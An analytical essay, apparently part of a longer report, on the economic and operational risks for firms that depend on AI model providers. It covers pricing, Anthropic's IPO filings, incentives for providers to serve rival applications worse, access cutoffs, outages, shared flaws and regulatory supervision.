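So far, prices have mostly fallen. The cost of reaching a given score on the Aider coding test, for example, has dropped sharply. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in spring 2025, and it charges $2 for the much more capable Sonnet 5.5. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

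A customer that needs the best model saves less. The table applies prices from Sacra to the earlier hypothetical feature, for which an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $5 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $10 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $25 |

If Sonnet can safely change a firm's software, the firm pays a fifth of what it would pay for Fable. But cheaper tokens don't guarantee a smaller bill, because agents can work for longer and take on more tasks. A firm that switches from Fable to Sonnet and then gives its agents six times as much work would pay $30 instead of $25. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described businesses' growing resistance to such costs. It quoted the finance chief of Fireblocks, a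 digital-asset company, warning against three- or five-year bets on any AI company.

Providers can also raise the effective price by lowering usage limits. An individual subscription to Claude costs between $20 and $200 a month and includes a limited amount of use. Suppose a $200 plan covers 400 coding tasks and the provider lowers the limit to 250. The price per task rises from 50 cents to 80 cents. In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits on top of its existing limits. It said some subscribers ran Claude Code around the clock, while others shared or resold their accounts. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

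Business plans put more of the risk of heavy use on the customer. Sacra reports that Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per user per month, for at least 20 users, and then charges for all model use at API rates. The customer pays both an access fee and a usage fee, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Anthropic also charges 8 cents an hour to host an active agent, on top of tokens. An agent that ran all year would cost about $700 to host, probably much less than its tokens would cost.

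None of this looks like a monopolist charging as much as customers will pay. A monopolist can cut prices too, if that brings in enough extra use, but Anthropic also had to respond to cheaper models from OpenAI and Chinese developers.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has had to publish its accounts. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added third-quarter results to those in its first filing a week earlier.

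In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is a gross margin of about 85% (Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*). If Anthropic had halved its prices and use had stayed the same, its revenue would still have been more than three times the cost of serving customers.

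A high gross margin doesn't prove that a model provider has market power, because it excludes the cost of developing the models. Software companies also spend heavily on a product before they sell it, and many have gross margins almost as high. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

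Anthropic is much more firmly committed to its suppliers than its customers are to it. It has agreed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. At the end of September, its customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future spending. Kahn notes that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

These commitments could push prices up or down. When Anthropic has too little capacity, as it did in the third quarter, it has a reason to tighten limits or charge more. If demand falls short, it still has to pay for idle machines, so almost any price above the cost of electricity is worth accepting. A firm that signs a long contract during a shortage may therefore be overpaying a year later.

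The accounts also show how much Anthropic depends on its largest customers. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that compete with Claude Code and also offer other companies' models. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%.

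That 25% comes to about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion for each of the five. A customer of that size could cut Anthropic's revenue by 5% by leaving, which gives it real bargaining power. About 250 customers had paid more than $10 million over the previous year, and over 1,900 had paid more than $1 million. But a $1 million customer provided only about 0.003% of the total, so its departure would barely affect Anthropic's revenue.

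Small buyers don't necessarily benefit when large ones negotiate lower prices. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years and give up the right to cancel. These private discounts don't help a wholesaler that pays the list price. The thousands of other customers who are free to leave protect it more, because Anthropic can't raise its list price without losing some of them.

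Anthropic's slowing growth suggests that this threat is real. Its revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to stronger models from OpenAI, and also mentions the dispute over keeping customers' data. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, so the slowdown doesn't show that many existing customers left.

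### When worse service for rivals pays

A provider that sells applications as well as models has a reason to treat some customers worse than others. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) works out when the provider would gain by doing so. The paper assumes a single provider that sells model access to rival application makers and also sells its own application. The provider chooses how well to serve each application on a scale from 0 to 1, where service includes speed, reliability, usage limits and access to features.

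The values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Weight of the model's service in an application's overall quality | 0.6 |
| mᵤ | Provider's margin on each sale of its own application | 1.43 |
| sᵤ | Market share of the provider's application | 0.3 |
| sᵣ | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| γ | How fast the cost of better service rises | 0.2 |
| p × ρ | Price of access times the probability that a rival buys it | 0.16 |
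| η | Percentage of rivals lost when their service gets 1% worse | 0.39 or 1.16 |
| qᵤ, qᵣ | Quality of service for the provider's application and for a rival's | To be found |

The provider improves its own application's service until a further improvement costs as much as it earns. In the standard demand model that Besanson uses, the gain is α × mᵤ × sᵤ × (1 − sᵤ), because better service wins customers from everyone else. The extra cost is γqᵤ. Setting them equal gives:

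α mᵤ sᵤ (1 − sᵤ) = γ qᵤ

With the invented values, the left side is about 0.18. Dividing by 0.2 gives a quality of 0.90 for the provider's own application.

Better service for a rival makes it more likely to keep buying access, which is worth pρη/qᵣ to the provider. Against this, the provider has to pay for the service, and its own application loses some customers to the improved rival. It therefore stops improving the rival's service when:

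pρη / qᵣ = γ qᵣ + α mᵤ sᵤ sᵣ

If η is 0.39, this gives a quality of about 0.50, so the gap between the two applications is 0.40. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the general condition for a gap. The provider serves rivals worse if:

α mᵤ sᵤ [(1 − sᵤ) + sᵣ] > pρη / qᵣ

In the example, the left side is 0.206 and the right side is about 0.125. Dividing the difference by γ gives the gap of 0.40 again. If η is 1.16 instead, the provider raises its rivals' quality to 0.90, both sides equal 0.206 and the gap closes. The example holds market shares fixed to keep the arithmetic simple, but in the full model they would change with quality.

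Most of the gap in this example arises because good service earns the provider more in its own application than in someone else's. If the provider ignored the customers its application loses to rivals, the last term in the second equation would disappear and it would set rivals' quality at 0.56. Holding rivals back therefore accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.40 gap, and the difference in earnings accounts for the other 0.34. An investigator who measured the gap could easily mistake all of it for sabotage.

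A provider has more reason to serve rivals well when it earns more from selling them access. With η at 0.39, the gap would also close if the provider earned about three times as much from each rival and the rivals stayed. A cap on access prices could therefore lead to worse service, much as a cap on usage fees leads to higher access fees in Athey and Scott Morton's model.

### How easy switching protects customers

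The two cases in the example differ only in how strongly rivals react to bad service, which η measures. When η is 0.39, a 10% drop in quality drives away about 4% of rivals. When η is 1.16, the same drop drives away about 12%, and the provider loses too much revenue for the quality gap to be worthwhile. Besanson's η combines rivals closing down, moving to another provider and sending part of their work elsewhere, so anything that makes switching easier should raise it.

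A provider may also treat its customers well until they are locked in, a strategy Besanson calls "open early, closed late". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up earns $5 million a year with good service. It could earn $4.5 million with another provider, but moving would cost $1.5 million. The provider can serve it well in the first year, then let service decline in the second until the start-up's profit falls to $3 million, which is all it would make by leaving. A contract that fixes only the price per token doesn't prevent this kind of hold-up, because the provider lowers quality instead of raising the price.

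Besanson's model has only one provider, so it probably overstates the danger for a customer with several possible suppliers. He defends this assumption by pointing out that a customer can depend on one provider even when others exist, for example if it has designed a product around a particular AI model's features. But he accepts that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive, and he leaves competition between providers to later work. Competition might not help if every provider sold competing applications and served its rivals badly.

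Besanson also estimates the gap for real companies, at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products. He presents these as rough comparisons, but they don't seem to follow from his equation. With the values he lists for Google and 20 equal rivals, the equation gives a gap of at most 0.05, whatever the market shares. The estimates therefore seem too unreliable to use, but his conclusion that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives may still be right, because both have very widely used products of their own.

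If a model provider favours its own products, most firms that build their own software are at risk only indirectly. A wholesaler that writes a warehouse system for its own use takes no customers from Anthropic, so Anthropic gains nothing by serving it badly. The companies directly at risk are those that sell software built on a provider's model, such as Cursor. If one of them fails or gets a worse model, the wholesaler may lose a coding tool or a supplier that could have helped it avoid depending on a single provider.

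### Providers that compete with their customers

Model providers now sell products in many of the markets their customers serve. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, counts 13 specialised Anthropic tools, starting with Claude Code in February 2025. In May 2026, the company added agents for financial services, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business. Anthropic used to warn customers before launching a product that might compete with theirs, but no longer always does.

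A provider can see which customers' spending on its models is growing fastest, even if it never reads their prompts, and this gives it an advantage in choosing which markets to enter. Besanson cites a study by Zhu and Liu, who found that Amazon was more likely to start selling products that were already successful for its outside sellers. There is no public evidence that a model provider has used its customers' data this way.

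A model provider may also be able to charge less than its rivals can afford to. Suppose a programmer uses $500 worth of tokens a month at API prices (an invented figure) and pays Anthropic $200 for a subscription. If those tokens cost Anthropic 15% of the list price to serve, it spends $75 and still makes money. A rival coding tool that buys the same tokens at list price would lose $300 on a $200 subscription, though large customers probably pay less than list price. Lawyers call this kind of pricing a margin squeeze. Besanson doesn't model it, because he studies only non-price ways a provider can favour its own products.

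In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking outside coding tools that let people use their Claude subscriptions instead of paying API prices. It said these tools broke its terms and caused technical problems that were hard to diagnose. The tools could still use the API, but their users lost the lower price. A provider has a reasonable interest in limiting what a discounted subscription covers, but the block made Claude Code cheaper to use than its competitors.

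In the best-known refusal of access, the chief executive of the coding tool Windsurf, Varun Mohan, said in June 2025 that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had to look for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, though customers could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that computing capacity was short and that Anthropic wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

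OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. This fits Kaplan's explanation that the problem was OpenAI, not competition from Windsurf. It also shows how quickly a company can lose a model its customers want, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, according to Wired. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code in breach of terms that forbid customers from building competing services. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for comparisons and safety tests.

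A newer restriction applies to many more companies. PYMNTS reports that when Anthropic released one of its Mythos models in June 2026, it said it would weaken the model's performance for customers who use it to develop their own AI software or hardware. A restriction like this may protect against dangerous uses or copying, but it also weakens possible competitors.

Providers also keep some models for selected customers. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about a dozen partners because of the model's ability to find security flaws. Besanson models this as a second kind of foreclosure, which is more valuable to the provider when the restricted model is much better and when more customers are excluded. He accepts that safety can justify it, and notes in Anthropic's favour that it published its reasons, included its competitors Google and Microsoft among the partners,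 and promised wider release once it had suitable safeguards.

Gradual changes in quality are harder to judge than an open refusal. In early 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing capacity to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a temporary shortage, a change in the kind of work customers send or a flaw in the tests could look the same from outside. He proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own application and its API at the same times of day for several months. He knew of no public evidence in April 2026 that Anthropic favoured Claude Code in this way.

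Customers have responded as the switching argument predicts, by moving some of their business to other providers. Sacra cites a November 2026 Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Other application makers told The Information that they offer several models and know their industries better than a model provider does. Microsoft also added Claude to its Copilot products alongside OpenAI's models.

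### Software vendors can charge for access too

A firm that builds its own agents may also have to pay for access to its own data, because ServiceNow, SAP and Workday meter outside agents' connections. Suppose a wholesaler's agent handles 200,000 orders a year and looks up records in a vendor's software ten times per order. At an invented price of 1 cent per lookup, the wholesaler would pay $20,000 a year to read its own data. If the vendor raised the price to 5 cents, the bill would rise to $100,000.

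The vendor has some legitimate reasons to charge. An agent can send far more requests than an employee, and the vendor must pay for the machines that answer them. It may also need to make up for lost per-user fees. But the vendor also sells its own agents, so a high fee makes competing agents less attractive. A firm can compare the fee with the cost of running the vendor's own agent on the same task. If the vendor doesn't charge for the same lookups when its own agent makes them, it is doing more than recovering its costs.

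Besanson developed his condition for model providers, but it fits vendors at least as well. His η depends on how many customers leave when service gets worse, and leaving a system of record is usually much harder than changing models. Lindy tried DeepSeek on a small part of its work, which a firm can't do with a new accounting system. By this reasoning, SAP can discriminate against an outside agent more freely than Anthropic can against a coding tool.

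Vendors have already restricted some rivals. In May 2025, Salesforce changed the terms for Slack, its messaging service, to stop outside companies from copying and storing customers' messages in bulk. This affected Glean, which sells a tool for searching across all of a company's software. Salesforce said the change was meant to protect customers' data. In March 2025, Celonis, which analyses how businesses work, sued SAP in a US court, alleging that SAP's fees and restrictions made it too expensive for customers to share their own data with outside products.

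Anthropic would find it hard to replace an SAP product if it had to pay SAP for every record its agent read. But SAP needs good models for its own agents, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that sell them. Each can therefore put pressure on the other, though the customer may end up paying both.

### Duties not to discriminate

Besanson proposes rules he calls "Neutral Inference". A provider covered by them would have to give outside applications about the same service as its own applications, offer fair terms to similar customers and keep records of how its assistants choose between products. If it reserved its best model for some customers, it would have to publish its reasons, include everyone with a comparable legitimate need and explain what would allow a wider release.

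The rules would apply only to a provider that competes broadly with its customers, in a market where customers depend heavily on its model and can't easily leave. The regulator would also need evidence of discrimination, such as a quality gap above 0.1. Discounts for large contracts and measures against abuse would remain legal. Besanson wants to allow small gaps because no measurement is exact and because a provider that had to share every improvement equally might invest less.

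The benefits of such rules are hard to estimate. Besanson puts the annual harm from current discrimination at between $35 billion and $95 billion, but he gets this range by multiplying numbers of users by an assumed loss of about $8 to $25 each. He also relies on the gaps that his equation fails to produce. The burdens are more certain. Regulators would have to test services that change every few weeks, and providers would have to document why two requests were treated differently. The rules also conflict with security, since a provider may slow or refuse a request for reasons it doesn't want attackers to know.

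A regulator could go further and forbid model providers to sell applications. This would remove their motive to favour their own products, but customers would lose products such as Claude Code, which a provider can improve together with the underlying model. Besanson considers a ban a last resort. He also advises against basing access prices on cost, because providers would have less reason to innovate. Athey and Scott Morton are more open to price regulation, though they too warn that limiting profits may discourage providers from developing better models.

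Neutral Inference is a proposal, so a company that loses access today must rely on its contract or on general competition law. US competition law offers little help. The Supreme Court ruled in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist usually has no duty to supply its rivals, and in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) it rejected margin-squeeze claims where no such duty exists. The company would also have to show that the provider has monopoly power or is likely to gain it, which would be difficult while several providers compete and their market shares change every few months.

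European law is more favourable to customers. Dominant companies have special duties, and courts generally presume dominance at a market share of 50%. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of US business spending on model APIs at 55% in 2026, but a European court would look at a different geographic area and might define the market more broadly. A margin squeeze by a dominant company can be illegal, and in 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that Google had broken the law by favouring its own shopping service in search results. An outright refusal to supply a rival is harder to challenge, because the rival traditionally has to show that it can't do business without the input. Windsurf, for example, could have offered its users models from Google or OpenAI instead.

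Such cases are slow. Besanson allows five to ten years for one, and the Google Shopping case took about 14 years from the start of the investigation to the final judgment. The EU passed its Digital Markets Act in 2022 to speed up enforcement by imposing duties on the largest platforms in advance. The act's list of services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but doesn't name AI models, so the act applies to a model provider only through a listed service.

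Customers of software vendors have somewhat clearer rights in the EU. Since September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud companies, including those that rent out software, to help customers move their data to a competitor. From January 2027, it also bans charges for switching. The Act deals less directly with customers that want to keep their accounting system and let their own agent read the records every day. Those customers would do better to agree the price of access before they sign or renew, when the vendor could still lose the sale.

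## What happens when a shared model provider fails or withdraws?

If several of a firm's programs rely on the same model, they all stop at once when that model becomes unavailable, even if the firm has fair terms of access. Engineers call this common-mode failure.

### Ten programs and one model

Suppose, hypothetically, that a firm runs ten programs and each is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten are down at once is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. But if all ten need the same model whenever they run, and only that model's outages stop them, they are all down together 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

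| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of programs down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Time with at least one program down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Time with all ten down | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

The average is the same, and the shared model gives the firm more hours in which everything works. If an order has to pass through all ten programs, any single failure stops it. Independent failures would then hold up orders 9.6% of the time, compared with only 1% for failures of the shared model. The shared model is worse when the firm can cope with losing one program but not ten. Staff can enter orders by hand for a morning, but not if they also have to run the payroll and answer every customer.

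### Programs that need the model only for repairs

If the firm needs the model only to change its programs, an outage matters only when a program needs an urgent repair while the model is down. If each of the ten programs needs two urgent repairs a year, at random times, and the model is unavailable 1% of the time, one repair will fall during an outage every five years on average. Most outages end within hours, so the firm can usually wait.

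A long withdrawal is more serious. During the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable, this firm would have expected about one urgent repair and had a 65% chance of needing at least one. It could probably have used another model, unless only Fable 5 was good enough for the repair.

Many firms can need urgent repairs at the same time. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used in a huge number of Java programs, and firms everywhere had to repair their software in the same few days. If that happened now, many of them would turn to the same few models at once. Keeping the last working version of each program protects a firm against its own bad changes, but that version would also contain a flaw like Log4Shell. Somebody would have to fix the code, which the firm's staff may never have read.

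### Outages at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had an outage from 05:32 to 11:54 UTC on October 7, 2026, according to NoCrash's *OpenAI outage on October 7, 2026* (2026). NoCrash, which sells monitoring for automated workflows, warns that these workflows often stop without an alarm, so a firm may first learn of the problem from a customer.

The damage would have depended on where a firm was. The outage ended at 7:54 a.m. in New York, before most offices opened, but that was 1:54 p.m. in Paris. The insurer whose claims desk can handle 1,000 claims a day with a model and 300 without would have fallen about 430 claims behind if its office were in Paris, opened from nine to five and lost every request during the outage. Its 20 clerks have no spare time on a normal day, so clearing the backlog would take almost nine clerk-days of overtime.

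The share of requests that fail matters as much as how long the outage lasts. On June 10, 2025, OpenAI had trouble for most of a day after a routine update cut many of its servers off from the network. OpenAI reported that about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed at the worst point. If one request in four fails at random, a program that tries three times gets an answer 98% of the time. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an older outage in which failures peaked at 75%. At that rate, three tries would get an answer only 58% of the time, and the repeated requests would add to the load on the servers still working.

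That older outage was a common-mode failure. OpenAI had two copies of a database that its services needed to check who was making a request. Maintenance made both copies fail at once, and OpenAI couldn't revive either or start replacements in other regions. It restored its services only after its supplier brought two new copies into use.

Anthropic's outages in late 2026 were shorter, but one of them hit almost all its models. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reports of errors on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and others. Anthropic deployed a fix within 18 minutes, and the service looked normal again after 78. A firm that planned to fall back on a smaller Claude model would have gained nothing. The next day only Haiku 5.5 had errors, for 32 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 24 November 2026* (2026),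 so the same plan would probably have worked.

A payment problem can also cut a firm off from its provider. On December 2, 2026, some of Anthropic's customers remained blocked because the extra credits they had bought arrived late. The problem lasted 74 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 2 December 2026* (2026). A firm can easily avoid this by topping up before its balance runs out.

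Researchers have rarely measured how outages affect the people who depend on a model. In one exception, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just been in the news. This is good evidence that many people lose the same tool at the same moment. We can learn little from it about software that calls a model, because that software can't do the model's work itself, as a trader can by reading the news.

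### Models that change or disappear

Providers retire old models to free up computers for new ones. They usually give months of notice, but in March 2023 OpenAI gave users only three days when it said it would shut down Codex, an early model for writing code. Researchers at Princeton counted about 100 academic papers that relied on it. After protests, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers. A firm that relied on Codex would have had three days to choose a replacement, adapt its prompts and test the results.

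A new version of a model can also break a customer's software without being any worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code that a computer can't run. Software that ran the June version's answers automatically would have failed most of the time, but a firm could have fixed this by deleting the marks.

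Providers let business customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which prevents such surprises until the provider retires that version. But a fixed version doesn't guarantee consistent quality. In August and early September 2025, Anthropic had three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of work. Anthropic later reported that this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own tests didn't detect the problems at first, and the company took weeks to tell them apart.

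The insurer would hardly have noticed. If the model normally gets 40 of 1,000 claims a day wrong, and misdirecting a request doubles its chance of error, then misdirecting 16% of requests all day would raise the number of errors to about 46. But chance alone moves the daily total up or down by about six, so the insurer couldn't distinguish one such day from a normal one. It would need about four in a row for reasonable evidence of a problem. An outage is easier to deal with in this respect because everyone can see it.

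### Access that a government or a provider takes away

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the GitHub output of professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. In the first version of their study, which covered over 8,000 users, the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered as people found ways around the block.

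The result was less clear in an expanded study of more than 36,000 users. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italians briefly produced slightly more and better code, and experienced ones did less routine work. The estimated drop of one half therefore looks too large. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, and few people had built anything that needed it.

In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, a US company, after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Some agencies had up to six months to phase the products out. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California suspended much of this in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

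The dispute between Anthropic and the government affected companies that weren't part of it. A defence contractor that had built its software with Claude had to ask its lawyers whether it could keep using Claude in its government work, even though the model was still running and Anthropic was still willing to sell it. A firm with government customers can therefore lose a provider in practice because of a dispute between the provider and the government.

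Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first, which would give customers some warning. If it ordered a withdrawal, every European firm that used the model would lose it at the same time, and if the model was closed, none would have a copy to keep using.

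Providers also choose whom to serve. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies from places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. A firm can therefore lose access to Anthropic's models if a company from one of those places buys it.

Cursor also faced a cutoff after a change of ownership. According to *A Single Foundation, Every Floor*, a newsletter article from The AI Corner, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company in late August 2026. Within days, OpenAI moved to end Cursor's access to its models, citing its experience of Musk's companies breaking contracts. It gave Cursor about ten weeks' notice, until November 12, whereas Anthropic had given Windsurf less than five days a year earlier. OpenAI's models had handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic promised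 more capacity for Claude in Cursor. A firm that had built everything around one of OpenAI's models might have found ten weeks barely enough to switch.

A provider could also run out of money. The AI Corner puts OpenAI's 2025 operating expenses at $34 billion, against revenue of about $13 billion, and both OpenAI and Anthropic owe large fixed payments for computing in the years ahead. If either failed, somebody would probably buy its models and keep selling them, since they would still bring in revenue. The new owner might not keep the same prices or every version.

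### One flaw in many firms' programs

A model can also cause trouble for many firms while it is working normally, by making the same mistake for all of them. Suppose 1,000 firms each write a similar tool, and 50 of the tools contain a serious flaw. An attacker would have to find 50 flaws if 50 programmers had each made a different mistake, but only one if a single model had made the same mistake 50 times, which would make attacking the tools much more profitable.

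No study seems to have compared private code from many firms to see how often this happens, but some experiments come close. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked it for references to nonexistent packages (ready-made components). Commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models 21.7%. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. An attacker can publish a harmful package under such a name and wait for agents to install it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer agents can check whether a package exists, but that check doesn't help once an attacker has published one under the invented name.

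In early 2026, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a strong password 50 times and got the same one 18 times. The password would look strong to anyone who saw it once, but an attacker who had asked Claude the same question could guess it at the first attempt. An agent can avoid this by calling a proper random-number generator.

The best evidence from real applications concerns Lovable, a product that builds web applications from descriptions. In 2025, researchers scanned 1,645 applications made with it and found 170 that let outsiders read users' data because their access rules were missing or wrong. The researchers worked for Replit, a competitor, but the flaw was real. It came from both the way Lovable connected applications to their database and the code its models wrote.

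Firms that rent the same product also share its flaws, and those flaws reach every customer, not just one in ten, but a SaaS vendor can correct its product once for everybody. The 170 Lovable applications had many separate owners, each of whom had to learn of the problem and fix it, and a good number of them couldn't program. A model provider can stop its next model from repeating a mistake, but it can't correct the programs its customers already run.

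### Two failures before AI

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

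A model outage is milder than the CrowdStrike failure because customers' computers keep working, and programs can resume as soon as the model returns. The insurer would still have its backlog, but nobody would have to go to each machine to fix it. Errors by agents that can change records would be closer to the CrowdStrike case. If a faulty update led an agent to enter wrong amounts in the accounts for 78 minutes, the firm would still have to find and correct every wrong entry after the provider fixed the fault, and some might already have led to payments.

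The failure of Amazon's cloud on October 20, 2025 resembles a model outage more closely. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left a blank in the records that tell programs where to find one of Amazon's databases. The fault was in only one of Amazon's regions, but it disrupted thousands of companies over about 15 hours. Many of them had never chosen that region and depended on it through another vendor. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an outage that month as proof of how heavily British finance relies on a few suppliers.

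### Were many small vendors safer?

The Amazon failure shows that a firm with ten separate vendors always had a much higher chance than 1 in 10²⁰ of losing them all at once. If each of the ten programs is down 0.9% of the time for reasons unrelated to the others, and 0.1% of the time because all ten vendors rent the same cloud, then all ten are down together about 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If the firm replaces them with programs that share a model and are all down together 1% of the time, its risk of losing all ten at once grows tenfold. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

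Small vendors have their own weaknesses. A vendor with 20 employees may have nobody awake to fix a fault at night, and can go out of business or sell itself to an owner who neglects the product. Banks have to report serious incidents, so there are some figures on how often suppliers are to blame. Outside suppliers caused one third of failures across the EU, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). The Banque de France's Denis Beau put the share at 60% for serious incidents in France, including those only indirectly linked to a supplier, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026). The two figures count different things, but either way banks had plenty of trouble with suppliers before they depended much on AI models.

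Using several vendors protects a firm from problems that start at one of them, such as a bankruptcy or a bad update. Having many vendors also helps the wider economy by spreading failures over time. If 50 payroll vendors each fail one day a year, a few workers are paid late on many different days, but if all 50 rely on the same model and it fails on payday, all the workers they serve are paid late at once.

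Ten vendors that all call one model have ten sets of weaknesses and one shared point of failure, and a bank that buys from them may not know that they share it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ask firms about such dependence in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood the outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their vendors' assurances. About 100 firms completed the survey, so the percentages are uncertain.

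### Who supervises the providers

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) argue that customers check so little because evidence of a fault is worth collecting only if they can act on it, for example by leaving or winning compensation. In their model, a customer with switching cost s keeps only 1/(1 + s) of its power to act. It therefore checks less, which makes the vendor less likely to face a penalty, so the vendor spends less on preventing harm.

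In the paper's example, which uses assumed values, the customer keeps a tenth of its power when s is 9, and the chance of harm is 37%. Cutting s to 1 lowers that chance to 27%. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero, and the customer no longer needs to check anything. The zero depends on the assumed values, but the reasoning supports outside supervision of vendors that customers can't easily leave.

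Financial regulators have gone furthest in this direction. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let them supervise technology companies that many financial firms depend on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that regulators start from registers in which firms list their technology contracts, then assess each supplier. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the criteria, which include how much damage a large failure would do and how important the firms that rely on the supplier are. Regulators also consider how easily firms could replace a supplier.

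In November 2025, European regulators designated 19 companies for joint oversight. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. There is no timetable for adding them.

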